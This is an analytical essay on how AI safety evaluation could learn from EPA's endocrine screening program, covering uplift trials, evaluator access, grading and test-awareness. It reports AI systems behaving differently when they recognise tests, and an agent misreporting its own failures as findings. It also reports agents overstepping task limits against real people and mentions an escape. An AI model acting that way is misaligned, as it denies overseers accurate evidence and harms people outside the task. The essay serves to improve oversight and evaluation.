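In the podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discuss why benchmark saturation is less alarming than it seems and how AI can speed up the writing of new tests. This speedup is plausible for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI helps less with testing whether a model would help a person carry out an attack.

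Developers also avoid EPA's delay partly by skipping validation, the step that caused it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, 30 points more than with the standard setup. EPA's validators would have called this a reliability problem, since the result depends on how the laboratory runs the test. A difference that large could easily determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

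### Too few slow tests

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes something close to two tiers, in which developers would use benchmarks as stand-ins for harmful uplift and run human studies on the highest-priority scenarios. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the term implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

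The largest public trial of this kind in biology shows why the human studies matter and how much time and effort they take. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Participants worked on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

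The models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but they made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did get further through most of the intermediate steps. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate (the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates was 0.24 to 2.62).

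If everyone had attended every session, the sessions would have totaled almost 24,000 hours. The results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session, when newer models were already in use. Computer-based work can also be slow. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), one group of ten people spent two months on written and multiple-choice tasks.

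Outside evaluators rarely have that long. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch and is at the developer's discretion.

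Some tests take longer than the access period. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which a model must rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. A single run on one of its largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. An evaluator with one week of access could not finish that run, and one with 20 business days could finish it once.

Government capacity is larger but easily disrupted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 leading systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That is about 15 a year, compared with nine chemicals a year in the EDSP's first round, though AISI may not have fully assessed every system. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people beyond the limits of their task. It paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations to improve security,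 and GPT-6 Astra came out during the pause. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute could resume most work around October 1.

Expert grading is another bottleneck. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organization's work, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. This took more effort than most benchmarks, but it revealed mistakes that a simple score could hide. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models under study.

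GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65 percent of the standards on average. Three weeks later, Epoch AI published hand-graded results for their successors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Careful grading can keep up with new versions if the tasks and graders are ready.

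Automation could relieve some of the shortage. RAND tested a simple method of having an AI model grade answers against a single rubric. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-experts, while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. Experts are harder to replace, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Automated grading also does not shorten a trial in which people have to learn a skill.

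The shortage of time and staff in AI assessment closely parallels the EDSP's, and may be a more serious constraint than it was there. After 2015, the main problem was that EPA was not making decisions, whereas AI evaluators would still lack time and staff even if more decisions were made.

### Owners, dates and moving criteria

AI frameworks improve on the EDSP by naming who decides, but they are weaker on dates. Most of Anthropic's deadlines, for example, are for reports and comments on those reports, not for finishing a human trial or outside test.

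An AI model's owner is usually also its seller, and an outside body can rarely require it to run more tests. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, but says the institute does not seek to impose requirements. The US government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June, which shows that it can stop a product, but not that anyone has a duty to order a confirmatory test.

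Outsiders have reason to be suspicious when criteria change after the results, as EPA's did for wildlife and Anthropic's did for automated research. AI assessors have a better excuse, because they can't keep using a test that every model passes. Epoch AI sensibly dropped a chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, but this removed a success from the average. If five kinds of task average 65 percent and a sixth scores 100, leaving out the sixth lowers the overall average from 71 to 65. EPA's re-evaluation could only remove positives, whereas dropping an easy task removes passes, but both changes make results from different years hard to compare.

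### When waiting is cheap and when it is expensive

An AI developer loses sales while it waits to release a model, unlike the maker of a pesticide already on the market, so it is usually under pressure to hurry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical tests of AI models, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release. Some past releases allowed only a few hours or days, which the standard treats as a sign of hurried risk management.

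The EDSP's default does apply inside the company, since employees can use the model before the assessment ends. It also applies after release. If new evidence raises doubts about a model already on sale, customers can normally keep using it until the developer or a government acts.

New versions also arrive much faster than new pesticides. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within about two months. Claude Fable 5.2 was considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30 percent faster (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), so customers had good reason to switch. With a new version every two months, about four would appear between the biology trial's first session and its publication. If a result applied only to the version tested, every version might go off sale before its result was published.

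Assessors therefore have to decide how much evidence carries over. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for minor updates and deeper access for significant jumps in ability. This would save capacity, but small updates add up. Ten updates that each raise some measure of ability by 7 percent almost double it. It would be safer to compare each new version with the last one that went through the slow tests than with the previous release.

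### Models that recognize tests

AI models, unlike chemicals, can sometimes detect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96 percent of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

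Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). But a model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently. Two studies from November 2026 on this question seem at first to disagree.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The rate for Fable 5.1 barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

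The same year, OpenAI compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real-world situations. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six succeeded less often in the evaluations, so the tests made them look worse. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

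These findings are fairly consistent with each other. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behavior revealed both that it was being tested and what the test measured. The effect of awareness may depend on whether a model correctly guesses the test's purpose. If so, assessors cannot correct for awareness with a fixed margin, because it can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

A model's awareness of being tested can also make a screen less sensitive, even if the test stays the same. If a model takes the shortcut 34 percent of the time, assessors have a 98 percent chance of seeing it at least once in ten independent runs. If the rate drops to 7 percent, that chance falls to 52 percent. EPA did not have this problem because its assays had fixed limits and pesticides did not adapt to them.

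Evidence from real use is one way around the problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behavior. Monitoring real use is less artificial than testing, but it can find problems only once people are using the model, so it cannot replace a check before release.

### Six design choices

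The EDSP's failures suggest six changes to AI assessment. Some have support from people who work on AI evaluation and governance, while others are inferences from the EDSP.

| Design choice | Failure in the EDSP | Source of the idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria fixed in advance | EPA changed its wildlife criteria after the results | Akhtar and colleagues on when to retire a test; *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* on registering studies in advance |
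| Reserved capacity for slow tests | Work came in one large batch, then stopped | Charnock and colleagues on longer access; the reserve is an inference |
| A dated decision with a named owner | Nobody had to order the wildlife studies by a set date | Frameworks already name owners; the date is an inference |
| Limits while a case waits | Pesticides stayed on sale | OpenAI already holds models at a stage; wider use is an inference |
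| Re-checks of negatives | EPA re-examined only the chemicals it had flagged | Inference |
| Published queue figures | Measures of progress lapsed | *STREAM (ChemBio)* on time to consider results; the rest is an inference |

Fixing criteria in advance means writing down which results trigger slower work and when a new test will replace an old one. If the criteria change later, assessors should apply both versions to recent models, including those that passed, and publish both sets of results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), written after trial runs with volunteers, argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behavior instead of using pass/fail criteria, partly because nobody needed a single "go/no-go" answer at the time.

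That reason is weaker now that companies and governments hold back or withdraw models over safety concerns. But rich description would still help explain a result, and a simple cutoff can fail. If the biology trial had used the criterion "AI must not double the success rate", its result would have been inconclusive, because its confidence interval included both 1 and 2. The criteria should therefore also state what happens in such cases.

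Reserved capacity means paying for testers before anyone knows which model will need them. If 15 models a year each need 20 business days from one team, they need 300 team-days a year. A team works about 250 days, so one is too few and two would be busy 60 percent of the time. The idle 40 percent looks wasteful, but it keeps waits short. For a single team, if models arrive at random and each takes 20 days, the average wait before testing starts is:

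*W* = 20 × *u* / (2(1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the share of time the team is busy. The wait averages 15 business days at 60 percent and 90 business days at 90 percent. Teams could use idle time to replace expired tests. More testers would still help little without access, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that developers and evaluators agree on access rights before a review begins. It concedes that the two sides may not foresee everything an evaluator will need, and that overly strict terms could stop evaluators from following up on an unexpected finding.

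Charnock and colleagues point out that longer access takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also change the model so much during the 20 days that the evaluators' results no longer describe the product. A short repeat of the most important tests on the final version would partly address this.

For each case that meets a trigger, one named person, ideally not someone responsible for the launch, should decide by a published date whether to order the slow tests. A second deadline should apply to the decision on their results. Deadlines can lead to a rushed pass, which was the internal complaint about EPA's 90-day reviews. This risk would be smaller if the existing limits on the model stayed in place after a missed deadline and any extension came with public reasons, but the person would still face pressure to decide.

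Interim limits could restrict a model to approved customers, block its riskiest uses or keep it off the open internet. They would delay useful products, such as a model that is dangerously good at hacking but can also help defenders find flaws first. A developer that waits alone may also lose customers to a less careful rival. If every version of every model waited four weeks, new versions would still arrive at the same rate, but customers would be four weeks behind. For products that last two months, that is a real drawback, though a much smaller one than losing half of each product's life. The limits would also have to cover employees, or developers could avoid them by keeping their strongest models in-house.

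Re-checking cleared models could catch those that developers have underestimated, like the one behind OpenAI's July escape. EPA could have re-examined a sample of its 52 chemicals, but there are too few leading AI models for sampling to reveal much. If assessors re-checked ten cleared models and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Assessors would learn more by re-checking every major model in one or two randomly chosen areas, using a different kind of test that the model is less likely to recognize. This would take scarce testers away from models that have already raised concern, so the re-checks would have to be small.

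Finally, developers and public testing bodies could publish how many models are waiting for slow tests, how long evaluators had access, how many decisions are overdue, and how many models went on sale before testing ended. Developers would reasonably object that these figures could reveal unreleased products and launch dates. Quarterly totals would reveal less, but with so few developers they would still reveal something. Organizations may also try to improve the figures without improving the work, as the suspensions in EPA's new-chemical reviews suggest. Published waits should therefore be in calendar days, including any time when the clock was paused.
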